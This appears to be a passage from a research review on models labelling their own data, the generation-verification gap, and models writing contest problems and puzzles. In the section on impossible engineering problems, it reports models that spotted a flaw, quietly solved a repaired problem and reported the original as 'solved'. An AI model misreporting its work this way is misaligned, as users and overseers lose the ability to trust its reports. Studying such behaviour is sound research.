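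On classification tasks, accuracy usually peaked with 500 to 1,000 self-labelled examples. For translation into languages such as Fijian and Sardinian, results peaked with 100 to 200. Adding more examples made the results worse. With correct labels, results kept improving at the same prompt lengths, so the growing number of wrong labels probably caused the decline, rather than the length of the prompt.

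With the confidence filter, the self-labelled examples scored higher than the 16 real ones on every task but one, where the scores were equal. Unfiltered examples scored lower than the real ones in 20 of 32 comparisons. The filtered results are somewhat inflated because Gu and colleagues reported the best-performing number of examples for each task.

To choose which inputs to label, MAPLE links each input to the others it most resembles, then picks the unlabelled ones most closely connected to 20 labelled examples. Gemini labels these, and for each test question MAPLE leaves out the examples least connected to it. Chen and colleagues compared this with labelling inputs picked at random. On GPQA, as the number of random inputs rose from 20 to 100, the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 36.2% to 33.1%. With MAPLE, it stayed at about 37%. On Banking77, which sorts customers' questions to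 a bank into 77 types, MAPLE reached 80.8% with 100 inputs, compared with 77.8% for random ones. Even with MAPLE, adding more Gemini-labelled examples sometimes made the results worse.

### Answering many questions together

Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, went further and used no correct labels at all. Instead of answering each question separately, their method looks for the set of answers that is most probable as a whole:

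maximize P(y₁, …, y_N | x₁, …, x_N)

Checking every combination would take far too long, since 100 yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore approximate the search. The model first answers every question without demonstrations. Then, over several rounds, it answers each one again with some of the other questions and their latest answers as demonstrations.

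They also call this unsupervised in-context learning, but their prompts contain guessed answers, whereas Agarwal and colleagues listed problems without answers.

| Model and test (accuracy, %) | No demonstrations | Guessed answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of 13 language tasks | 60.1 | 79.3 | 82.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, types of question (TREC) | 42.7 | 59.0 | 72.3 |
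| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 42.5 | 52.8 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 52.2 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MMLU-Pro | 37.3 | 36.4 | 38.7 |

On average, the guessed answers gave Llama most of the benefit of correct ones. Qwen's 39-point gain on GSM8K is too large to come from learning new mathematics through its own guesses, so it must already have been able to solve most of these problems. The demonstrations probably helped it use a suitable method and answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, correct answers barely helped Qwen and guessed ones lowered its score slightly. Gadetsky and colleagues point out that their method can improve a model only if correct demonstrations would help it too.

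GPT-4o gained less. Its accuracy on a test of recognizing 100 kinds of object in photographs rose from 76.1% to 79.0% with guessed labels, close to the 79.5% it reached with correct ones. On two sets of university-level questions with images, it gained 2.2 and 0.8 points.

### Labels that fit together

A set of answers can be probable as a whole and still be useless. If every demonstration has the answer "true", a model will confidently predict "true" for the next question as well. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to rule this out with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. It gives a set of labelled examples D the score

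U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other examples) − number of contradictions

The first term is high if the model can predict each label from the rest, and α sets how much this counts. The second term subtracts points for labels that contradict each other, such as "true" for two different answers to the same arithmetic problem.

The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step, the method picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels.

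Wen and colleagues tested the method on real questions, including whether a solution to a GSM8K problem was correct and whether a claim about a common misconception was true. Llama 3 models trained on the resulting labels did about as well as models trained on correct labels. The method was 80% accurate at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with about 60% for people.

The method did no better than guessing on a test that Wen and colleagues designed to be impossible. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem contained the word "sun". That poem was always labeled the better one, but the instructions only asked which poem was better. A model might notice that one poem in every pair mentions the sun, but nothing in the poems shows that this makes it better, and the model never saw the labels.

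Qiu and colleagues explain these results by asking where the missing supervision comes from. Their answer is that it is already in the model from its original training. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint log-probability, in which the model predicts each answer after seeing the earlier ones:

coherence = log P(y₁ | x₁) + log P(y₂ | x₂, x₁, y₁) + …

A set of answers with high coherence has a short description, because someone with the model needs little extra information to reconstruct the answers. Qiu and colleagues add this measure to a standard method for learning from a few correct labels, to keep the method from fitting those labels too closely. They prove that, among penalties based on description length, the one with the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy uses the model that most closely matches how the real answers arise. A model trained on a lot of human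 text may match common ideas of truth or helpfulness fairly well, but there is no reason to expect it to match one person's secret liking for poems about the sun.

### Proofs that unlabelled inputs can help

Theorists have also studied prompts with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Fan, Rosu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Semi-Supervised Learning*, show that a transformer can use the unlabelled examples to build a better representation of the data, which helps most when labels are scarce. *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes this ability to depth, the number of layers through which a transformer processes its prompt. With enough layers, a transformer can do something like repeated self-labelling without changing its weights.

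*Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers* (Liu and Yang, 2026) connects the process to expectation-maximization, a classical statistical method that estimates the label of each unlabelled point, uses those labels to improve its estimate of each class, and then repeats both steps.

Suppose a page has two groups of dots, one red and one blue, but only one dot in each group is labelled with its color. Those two dots may lie near the edges of their groups, so they are a poor guide to where each group is. Adding 100 real unlabelled dots shows where the groups are, and the two labelled dots show which is which. If a model that has seen only the two labelled dots invents the other 100, their positions will reflect the model's existing estimate of where the groups are.

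## Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

A model that is good at spotting its own mistakes can improve its pseudo-labels without outside help by answering each problem several times and discarding the answers it judges wrong. Song and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as the resulting gain in accuracy.

### How a check raises accuracy

Suppose a model answers one question 100 times and gets it right 60 times. It then checks every answer, approving 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. That leaves 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so 77% of the remaining answers are right, a gap of 17 points over the original 60%.

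Let p be the share of answers that are right, r the share of right answers that the model approves, and q the share of wrong answers that it approves. Then

accuracy after the check = pr / (pr + (1 − p)q)

gap = p(1 − p)(r − q) / (pr + (1 − p)q)

As long as the model gets some answers right and some wrong, the gap is positive whenever r is larger than q. A check can therefore be quite unreliable and still help, if it is more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) similarly proves that when models check their work while they reason, the checks improve the results if the checking errors stay within certain bounds.

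Suppose only 20 of the 100 answers are right and the check is as good as before. It keeps 18 right answers and 32 wrong ones. The gap is still 16 points, but 64% of the remaining labels are wrong. If none of the original answers is right, the gap is zero however good the check is, because there are no right answers to keep.

Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the room for improvement, 1 − p. The relative gap is 43% in the first example and 20% in the second.

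This measure compares answers to the same question, so a model can't increase the gap by skipping hard questions. Someone cleaning a dataset can increase it by dropping hard questions, but the remaining dataset is easier, as happens with the majority vote in Synthetic Prompting.

### Where the gap appears and where it vanishes

Song and colleagues found that the relative gap grew with the amount of computation used to train the model. They describe the gap as zero or negative for small models, although they report some positive values, such as for Qwen-2 0.5B. When a model repeatedly trained on the answers it had approved and then checked its new answers, it stopped improving after two or three rounds.

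On trivia questions, the gap was close to zero. This makes sense if a model can check a remembered fact only by recalling it again. On Sudoku, only the largest models had a gap, even though a simple procedure can check a completed grid. The procedure helps only if the model can apply it to every row, column and box without a mistake.

A small model can learn to check answers that it cannot produce. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding one can take a long search, but checking one only requires following the route. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, to tell correct cycles from incorrect ones. It reached 99.3% accuracy on new networks but could not produce any correct cycles, even for networks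 in its training data.

Checking is also easier than solving for some strong models on hard mathematics. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to difficult open-ended problems, and people judged every step. Each model then judged its own steps, and consistently agreed with the human judges on a larger share of steps than it had got right. The two shares would be equal if a model approved every step, so each model must have rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

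Agents that work in a computer's command line are particularly good at checking their own work, probably because they can run what they have built. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten of them. When a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time on average, and 90% of correct work passed. Accuracy rose by an average of 25 points between an agent's first complete attempt and its final one. The agents that were best at repairing faulty work also had the highest final accuracy. A model that is only cleaning labels doesn't need to repair bad answers, since it can discard them.

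### Recognizing a fact before being able to state it

Davidson and colleagues found a clear gap for facts, whereas Song and colleagues had found almost none. Of the three kinds of gap they distinguish, the factual one is easiest to trace to its source because researchers can control which facts they give a model. A computational gap depends on procedures that a model learns from many scattered examples, and an aesthetic gap has no objective measure.

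They invented 150 facts in six subjects, such as medicine and politics. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They stated each fact in ten different ways and trained eight models on the resulting sentences. The models were a small version (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger version (11 to 14 billion) from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2). The training data contained only statements. As training went on, they asked each model to supply the facts and to judge true and false versions of them.

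All the models could check the facts before they could state them. At some points in training, a model was well above chance at judging a fact that it almost never produced. The gap usually closed with more training, although the small Phi-4 model always had one. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the open ones, so the two scores are not on the same scale, but guessing can't explain why checking improved first.

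Davidson and colleagues then trained the models further on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models soon lost most of their ability to state the invented facts. Their ability to check those facts declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score, especially in the larger models.

In the last part of the experiment, the researchers replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to judge answers, they approved both the new one and the old one. The new sentences included no statement that the old answer was false, and some pairs of answers could both be true, since a disease can have two cures. Still, such a model would be bad at finding outdated labels.

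Leading models show a similar pattern with real facts. Davidson and colleagues tested models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families on S&P 500 closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could both produce and check facts that were widely covered on the web, and could do neither for the most obscure ones. For facts in between, they were better at checking answers than producing them. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it approved 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, these rates imply that GPT 5.4 will approve only the right score about 70% of the time, only the wrong one about 2% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

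More reasoning did not close the gap. The models were also worse at rejecting wrong answers that were nearly right. When asked whether a song had held a certain position in the American singles chart in a certain week, they were better at rejecting a song picked at random from the top ten than one that had held that position a week earlier or later.

Davidson and colleagues think that Song and colleagues found no gap on trivia because their models had seen those facts often enough to both state and check them. The source of the wrong answers may also matter, since Davidson and colleagues supplied them, while Song and colleagues had each model check its own answers. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia probably associates the two strongly, and the same association will lead it to approve "Sydney" when it checks. A model cleaning its own labels also checks its own answers, so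 the results for invented facts probably overstate how well it would do.

### Models are lenient with their own mistakes

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six models answered the questions, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how convincing each mistake was. Every model was still more likely to accept its own mistakes, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for another model's mistakes.

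Suppose a model accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers. With an odds ratio of 2.3, it would accept about 50% of its own, and with 8.5, about 78%. This raises q in the formula above and shrinks the gap. Using a different model as the checker therefore helps even if that model is no better at the task.

A check can also do damage when the model replaces the answers it rejects. The method in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) has a model judge its answer, find the faulty step if it thinks the answer is wrong, and try again from there. The model rejected 75.7% of wrong answers and approved 74.9% of right ones. The method corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong.

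Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how good the model already is. If these rates were the same for every model, the corrections would outnumber the spoiled answers only for models that start below about 73% accuracy:

0.108(1 − p) > 0.039p, so p < 0.73

Simple checks may fail on easy tests because the model has few mistakes to correct and many right answers it could make wrong. In *SIEVE*, Kim tested six models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 2 to 31 billion parameters. Models of this size can now solve most GSM8K problems, and asking each of the six to check its own work did not raise its accuracy on that test.

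Knowing that an answer is wrong is also different from knowing why. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave small models the correct answers to questions they had missed and asked them to write hints for themselves. Hints that led to a right answer on the next attempt differed very little in meaning from hints that didn't, and longer hints were more often followed by wrong answers. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan suggest that long deliberation can get in the way of reasoning. Harder questions may also lead to both longer hints and more mistakes.

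A separate check is not always worth the extra prompt. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared such checks with the probability the model assigned to its answer when producing it, which needs no second prompt. For several models, the separate check was a better guide to correctness on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the results varied between models and sometimes with the wording of the prompt. The check's advantage also shrank considerably when the probability was calculated in a better way. Within the Qwen family, larger models did better, but a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters did badly on both tests.

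In a related test on competition mathematics, Jain (*The Self-Verification Cliff*) had frontier models from two families answer 86 AIME problems eight times each. The eight answers included a right one far more often than the model could pick one out. According to the paper's title, this difference widens as models become more capable. However, the comparison measures the models against a perfect checker. A model that is right 30% of the time on a problem has a 94% chance of at least one right answer in eight independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁸), so even a good checker can fall well short of that standard. The result shows how much a better checker would help, but the generation-verification gap can still be positive.

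### The Generative AI Paradox

*The Generative AI Paradox* is often cited as evidence that models are better at producing answers than at understanding them. It covers 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 first wrote answers, which people judged, and then picked the right answer from a list. On 10 of the datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at picking the right one.

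This finding is about how models differ from people. In symbols, with g for performance at producing and u for performance at understanding, the hypothesis is

if g(human) = g(model), then u(human) − u(model) > ε

where ε is a reasonably large margin. Suppose that a person and a model both write acceptable answers 80% of the time, and that the person picks the right answer from a list 98% of the time and the model 88%. The model fits the paradox, yet its score for picking is higher than its score for writing. The paradox and a positive generation-verification gap are therefore compatible.

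Some of the results do show that checking itself was poor. GPT-4 always picked the right news summary when the wrong options were obviously off topic, but its accuracy fell to 19% when they were subtly wrong, while people stayed consistently accurate. Models also often made mistakes about text they had just written. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then said that they had sketched only one.

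Producing a reply was also a more forgiving task than picking one. Almost any sensible reply continues a conversation acceptably, but picking one means dealing with whatever options the researchers supply, including those designed to mislead. Problem writers have a similar advantage over solvers, so in this respect the paradox has more in common with the claim that writing problems is easier than solving them than with the claim about checking.

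Both models are now several generations old, so the scores themselves say little about current ones.

### Training on the model's own verdicts

If a model can separate some of its right answers from its wrong ones, its verdicts on them can be used as training data. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how close this comes to training with correct verdicts. They used puzzles in which everyone is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. For example, Ann says, "Ben and I are both knaves." A knight could not say this, so Ann is a knave. Her statement is therefore false, so Ben is a knight.

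Checking an answer to these puzzles should be much easier than solving them. A puzzle with eight islanders has 256 possible answers, but checking one takes a single pass through the statements. Qi and colleagues had Gemma 3 models write several answers to each puzzle and judge every answer repeatedly. They dropped answers with verdicts that were too divided, and trained each model to prefer the answers it had approved over those it had rejected.

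The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 31.0% to 40.7% after one round based on its own verdicts, and to 46.6% after one round based on correct verdicts. Its own verdicts therefore gave about 60% of the gain that correct ones did. A second round based on its own verdicts added at most 2.6 points, while a second round based on correct ones raised the score to 53.2%. The best method without outside help, which moved from easy puzzles to hard ones, reached 44.8%.

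Results depended heavily on model size. The 1-billion-parameter model improved only from 7.8% to 8.4% after one round. It solved so few puzzles that even a good check could find few correct answers. The 12-billion-parameter model reached 52.8% when it could also revise its answers using its own feedback, close to the 53.6% it reached with correct verdicts.

A model can learn to check answers better, but the training requires problems with known answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models, rewarding one for solving mathematics problems and the other for correctly judging its own solutions. The table shows how well each version then judged another model's solutions, and its average score on six mathematics tests.

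| Model size | Checking, before training (%) | Checking, trained to solve (%) | Checking, trained to check (%) | Solving, trained to solve (%) | Solving, trained to check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that learning to solve does not improve checking, but learning to check does improve solving. Results from the two smaller models support the first claim, but the largest model's checking improved almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to check. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. Models trained only to check solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and the largest used about a quarter as much text.

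Neither kind of training could start from unlabeled problems, because the rewards depended on reference answers. A model could learn to check answers using an existing dataset, then apply the skill to problems it has written. Whether the skill carries over would depend on how similar the two sets of problems are.

### Checking the problem as well as the answer

All these experiments start from valid problems. A model that writes its own problems also has to detect the ones that make no sense, and checking a proposed answer is a poor way to do that.

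Some questions have no answer, such as "A rectangle has a perimeter of 20 and an area of 30. How long are its sides?" If someone proposes 4 and 6, we can reject the answer because the area would be 24. We would reject every other answer too, but no number of rejections proves that the question is impossible. To prove that, we need an argument that covers all rectangles, such as that a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 has an area of at most 25, which is the area of the square.

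Testing a single answer won't reveal that a question has no determinate answer. An example is "A rectangle has a perimeter of 20. What is its area?" An answer of 24 passes the check, because a rectangle with sides of 4 and 6 fits, but 21 would also pass, with sides of 3 and 7.

In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested whether models reject impossible problems that resemble ones they can solve. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems and verified the answers with two independent numerical methods. Each pair had a valid problem and a version made impossible by changing one detail. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down, and the loads raise its left end by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge shows the left end 2.84 mm lower. The prompt did not warn the models about faulty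 problems, but every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

Three recent Anthropic models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies. All 12 pointed out the flaw, but in 11 of them the model then solved a corrected problem, for example by ignoring the gauge, and reported the original as solved. A program that collected only the status and the numbers would not record the flaw. Eight of the 12 replies were about the same kind of beam, so the pattern may be less common with other flaws.

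Older models failed in other ways. Sonnet 5 rejected only 3 of the 30 impossible problems, and in 14 cases it ran a calculation that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion. How well a model solved problems only roughly predicted how well it rejected impossible ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of the 25 problems in a separate set and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7.

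About a day later, Yang and Wang retested four models with two prompts. The first was the original, and the second replaced the "cannot solve" option with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Sonnet 5 hit a usage limit partway through, so its figures cover 16 pairs.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected, original prompt | Impossible problems rejected, "flawed" offered | Valid problems solved, original prompt | Valid problems solved, "flawed" offered |
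|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

With the original prompt, Opus 5 rejected far fewer problems than the 23, 26 and 29 it had rejected in three earlier runs. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model had changed or was inconsistent. A single measurement of this ability is therefore not very reliable.

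Letting the models answer "flawed" nearly eliminated the failures, but three of the four models then solved fewer valid problems. This is probably worthwhile for someone cleaning a set of written problems, since a lost problem is easy to replace and a wrong label may go unnoticed. Asking about validity and asking for the answer in separate prompts would be safer still. If a model repairs a problem without saying so, its answer can be correct for the repaired version, and a second check that makes the same repair will approve that answer.

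### Labels for problems the model rarely solves

If a model can recognize its right answers, it can label a problem by trying until it finds one. So when the generation-verification gap is large, labelling a problem is closer in difficulty to writing it than one would expect from the model's accuracy on a single attempt.

How far this goes depends on the quality of the check. Suppose a model solves a problem that it has written in only 2% of its attempts. With a perfect check, it will find the right answer after 50 attempts on average. This is realistic for integrals, which a program can check. With a check that approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, only about 16% of the approved answers will be right:

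0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.16

Models' checks of their own reasoning are rarely even that good, so a model's judgments of answers are most useful for problems it already solves fairly often. For problems it can write but almost never solves, the labels still have to come from a stronger model, an exact checking procedure or an answer chosen in advance.

The gap doesn't directly show how easily a model writes valid problems. Yang and Wang's test is more relevant because a writer needs to recognize impossible problems, but their models judged problems that someone else had built. A model might be more lenient when checking its own problems, as the models in *Verification Mirage* were with their own answers.

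## Writing hard problems: programming contests and puzzle duels

The evidence on hard problems seems mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that models could write some contest problems they could not solve, but Henniger and Poesia concluded from their puzzle duels that creating good puzzles is substantially harder than solving them. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team defined success.

### Altering a contest problem

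A contest problem describes a task and sets limits on input size and running time. Contestants submit programs, and the judges run them on hidden tests. The setter therefore has to write a clear statement, a program that solves the problem within the limits, and tests that catch programs that are wrong or too slow.

Zhou and colleagues interviewed eight experienced problem setters, who all said they often start from an existing problem. Their system, AutoCode, likewise gives a model a random problem from Codeforces, a popular contest site, and has the model add, remove or change some of the conditions. The model also writes two programs that solve the new problem, one fast and one brute-force.

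Suppose the task is to count the pairs of numbers in a list that add up to 100. A brute-force program that checks every pair is hard to get wrong, but it needs about 20 billion checks for a list of 200,000 numbers. A fast program goes through the list once and keeps a count of the numbers it has already read, but it is easier to get wrong. AutoCode runs both programs on a large set of generated tests, including many small ones that the brute-force program can finish, and keeps the problem only if their answers agree.

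This filter removed 27% of the problems and raised the share of correct fast solutions from 86% to 94%. Out of every 100 problems, it discarded about 17 with correct solutions and ten with wrong ones, leaving about 69 with correct solutions and four with wrong ones. Losing the 17 is acceptable when new problems are easy to write. The two programs can also agree on a wrong answer, for instance if both are based on the same misreading of the problem statement.

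Expert contestants then graded the problems. Of those that passed the filter, over 80% were good enough to train models on, and 23% contained something new or creative. Only 3.2% were good enough for a top international contest. In one of these, the solver is given a grid of zeros and ones and must find the fewest row and column flips that turn some rectangle into a frame of ones around a block of zeros. Most of the problems combined known techniques, and few depended on a clever observation.

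The experts estimated that the new problems were 334 points harder than their seeds on the Codeforces scale. Under the usual rating formula, a contestant with an even chance of solving the seed would have about a 13% chance of solving the new problem. Problems that the experts considered novel were 498 points harder than their seeds, and the rest were only 108 points harder. The best problems came from moderately hard seeds. The model added little to very hard seeds, and the problems it made from easy seeds were still too easy.

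Models were very poor at recognizing the best problems. o3's quality ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the experts' ratings, although the experts agreed well with one another (0.71). o3 and GPT-4o also agreed well with each other (0.72), which suggests that they shared a standard very different from the experts'. A problem's difficulty predicted the experts' ratings better, with a correlation of 0.60, but this fell to 0.18 when a model had to estimate the difficulty. A model could write thousands of contest problems this way, but people would still have to find the few dozen worth using.

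### Puzzle duels

Henniger and Poesia took their format from Renaissance Italy, where mathematicians competed in public by setting problems for each other. In their version, each puzzle is a short Python function that takes an input and returns true or false. A solution is any input that makes the function return true.

Suppose the function tests whether the square of a whole number ends in 044. The proposer might choose 138, square it to get 19,044, and build the puzzle from the last three digits. An opponent could answer with 138 or with 362, whose square is 131,044. Running the function checks any answer, so the experiment needs no judge.

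The proposer has to submit a solution along with the puzzle. If that solution is wrong, the opponent gets a point. If it is right, the opponent tries the puzzle. The proposer gets a point if the opponent fails, and the round is a draw if the opponent solves it. Henniger and Poesia ran 918 duels among 18 models. Each duel had 14 rounds, with the models taking turns as proposer.

| Outcome of the round | Rounds | Share (%) |
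|---|---|---|
| The proposer's own solution was wrong | 3,621 | 28.2 |
| The solution was right and the opponent solved the puzzle | 7,141 | 55.6 |
| The solution was right and the opponent failed | 2,090 | 16.3 |

Proposers therefore failed to win 83.7% of rounds. Even GPT-5.5, the second-best model in both roles, won only 38.2% of its rounds as proposer, although it solved 97.6% of the valid puzzles it faced. This contrast is the main evidence for the conclusion that creating good puzzles is harder than solving them.

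### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

Let v be the share of puzzles that come with a correct solution, and s the share of those puzzles that opponents solve. The proposer's chance of winning a round is

v(1 − s) = 0.718 × (1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.16

If every puzzle had come with a correct solution, v would be 1, but proposers would still have won only 22.6% of rounds. More generally, when opponents solve over half of the valid puzzles, proposers must win less than half of their rounds. The scoring then makes proposing look harder than solving, even if proposers never make a mistake.

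A fairer comparison counts a puzzle as a success if it comes with a correct solution, whether or not the opponent solves it. By that standard, proposers succeeded 71.8% of the time, while opponents solved 77.4% of the valid puzzles, which narrows the gap to 5.6 percentage points. Nine of the 18 models had a higher success rate at writing valid puzzles than at solving them, and the other nine had the reverse. The table includes models from both groups.

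| Model | Own puzzles with a correct solution (%) | Opponents' valid puzzles solved (%) | Rounds won as proposer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8 | 98.9 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 33.6 | 89.3 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 88.2 | 28.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.6 | 88.5 | 13.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.8 | 69.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.2 | 72.9 | 11.6 |
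| GPT-4o | 25.2 | 20.8 | 0.1 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always wrote a valid puzzle but almost never defeated an opponent, because its puzzles were easy. Three other models later solved 96% of them, but only 23% of GPT-5.4's. Counting valid puzzles therefore favors models that write easy ones, while counting defeats penalizes them.

Even the figure of 71.8% understates how often the puzzles themselves were sound, because a puzzle can be fine when the proposer's solution is wrong. In one round, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for whole numbers u and v, with v above 10¹⁷, such that

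u² − 61v² = 1

Gemini used the theory behind this equation but made a mistake in a long multiplication and lost the round. The puzzle does have a solution, with u = 6,239,765,965,720,528,801 and v = 798,920,165,762,330,040, so Gemini had written a valid input and given it the wrong label. Other puzzles were broken, such as one in which GPT-5.5 wrote a 64-digit constant from memory and got one digit wrong. Henniger and Poesia did not count mislabeled puzzles and broken ones separately.

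Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MathDuels*, did separate them. They had 19 models write 30 mathematics problems each and attempt the other models' problems. When at least one solver missed a problem, GPT-5.4 checked whether the problem had a single well-defined answer and replaced the writer's answer if another one was right, so a sound problem still counted even if its writer had answered it wrongly. Of the 570 problems, 11 failed the check, so 98% were valid. Average solving rates ranged from 82.5% to 92.2% across the six fields of mathematics covered.

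By this measure, writing was easier than solving. The main weakness is that a model did the checking, and automatic checks of written problems have often been too lenient. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the first on 97.5% of 414 problems, which supports the checks, although both models could miss the same errors. The problems were also fairly easy for these models, and 39% were solved by every solver. Like Henniger and Poesia, Xu and colleagues concluded that writing problems that other models can't solve is harder than solving problems.

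Some of the duel results suggest that writing a hard puzzle takes more work than solving one. When GPT-5.5 ran at low effort, producing about an eighth as much text, its solving rate fell by only eight points, but the share of its puzzles that were valid fell from 90.3% to 33.6%. The difference was smaller for Claude Opus 4.7, whose solving rate fell by 6.5 points at low effort and whose validity rate fell by 12.6. A proposer at low effort apparently still attempts ambitious puzzles but makes mistakes in working out their solutions.

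Validity also fell as the puzzles got harder. Proposers could see the earlier rounds of a duel, including which of their puzzles the opponent had solved. In the first round, 22.5% of puzzles came with a wrong solution, and opponents failed on 16% of the valid ones. By the last round, these figures had risen to 27.7% and 26%.

### Problems that defeat their own writers

In AutoCode, models failed to solve about 4.2% of the problems they wrote, although experts judged those problems solvable. This is not firm evidence that the models couldn't solve them, because Zhou and colleagues count a problem as beyond the model's ability when its fast solution is wrong, and a second attempt might have succeeded. They also found that the model solved around 5% of the problems on some attempts but not on others.

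The published example shows how such a problem can arise. Two restaurant chains want to open branches at the junctions of a road network. Neighboring junctions can't have restaurants from different chains, and junctions two steps apart can't have restaurants from the same chain. Each chain must have at least one restaurant, and the goal is to open as many restaurants as possible.

For five junctions in a row, the model's sample answer allows three restaurants. In fact there is room for four. The first chain can take the first two junctions and the second chain the last two, with the middle one left empty:

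> A – A – empty – B – B

The rules are clear enough to determine an answer, but the model gave the wrong answer to its own example. That error would reasonably confuse a contestant, so calling the problem valid is somewhat generous. Zhou and colleagues mention flawed samples as a general weakness of the problems.

AutoCode's filter tends to remove these problems, because a wrong fast solution usually disagrees with the brute-force solution. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model could use these problems to improve itself, but experts still have to do slow checks to tell them apart from broken ones.

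After the duel tournament, Henniger and Poesia gave each model its own valid puzzles again, without the notes it had made while writing them. The models failed to solve 10% of the puzzles. Opponents had already solved about half of those, so roughly 5% of all valid puzzles were solved by the opponent but not by the writer on its new attempt. This is close to the 4.2% in AutoCode, but here too each model had only one new attempt.

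The writer had already supplied a correct solution for every one of these puzzles, whereas the writer of the AutoCode problems never had one, so someone else would have to supply the label. A puzzle writer can choose the answer first and then hide it, which is easy to do with cryptography. About half of GPT-5.5's puzzles used cryptography in some form. Three other models solved only 45% of the cryptography puzzles but 94% of those about rearranging or testing digits. This shows that a model can set a puzzle it could not solve from the question alone, though it does so by starting with information that the solver lacks.

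### Do better solvers write better problems?

In the duels, the models that solved the most puzzles also tended to win the most rounds as proposer. The rank correlation between the two was 0.81, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation between solving and the share of valid puzzles a model wrote was lower, at about 0.57, so solving skill was a better guide to who could write hard puzzles than to who could write valid ones. Haiku is the clearest exception, placing second for validity and fifteenth for solving.

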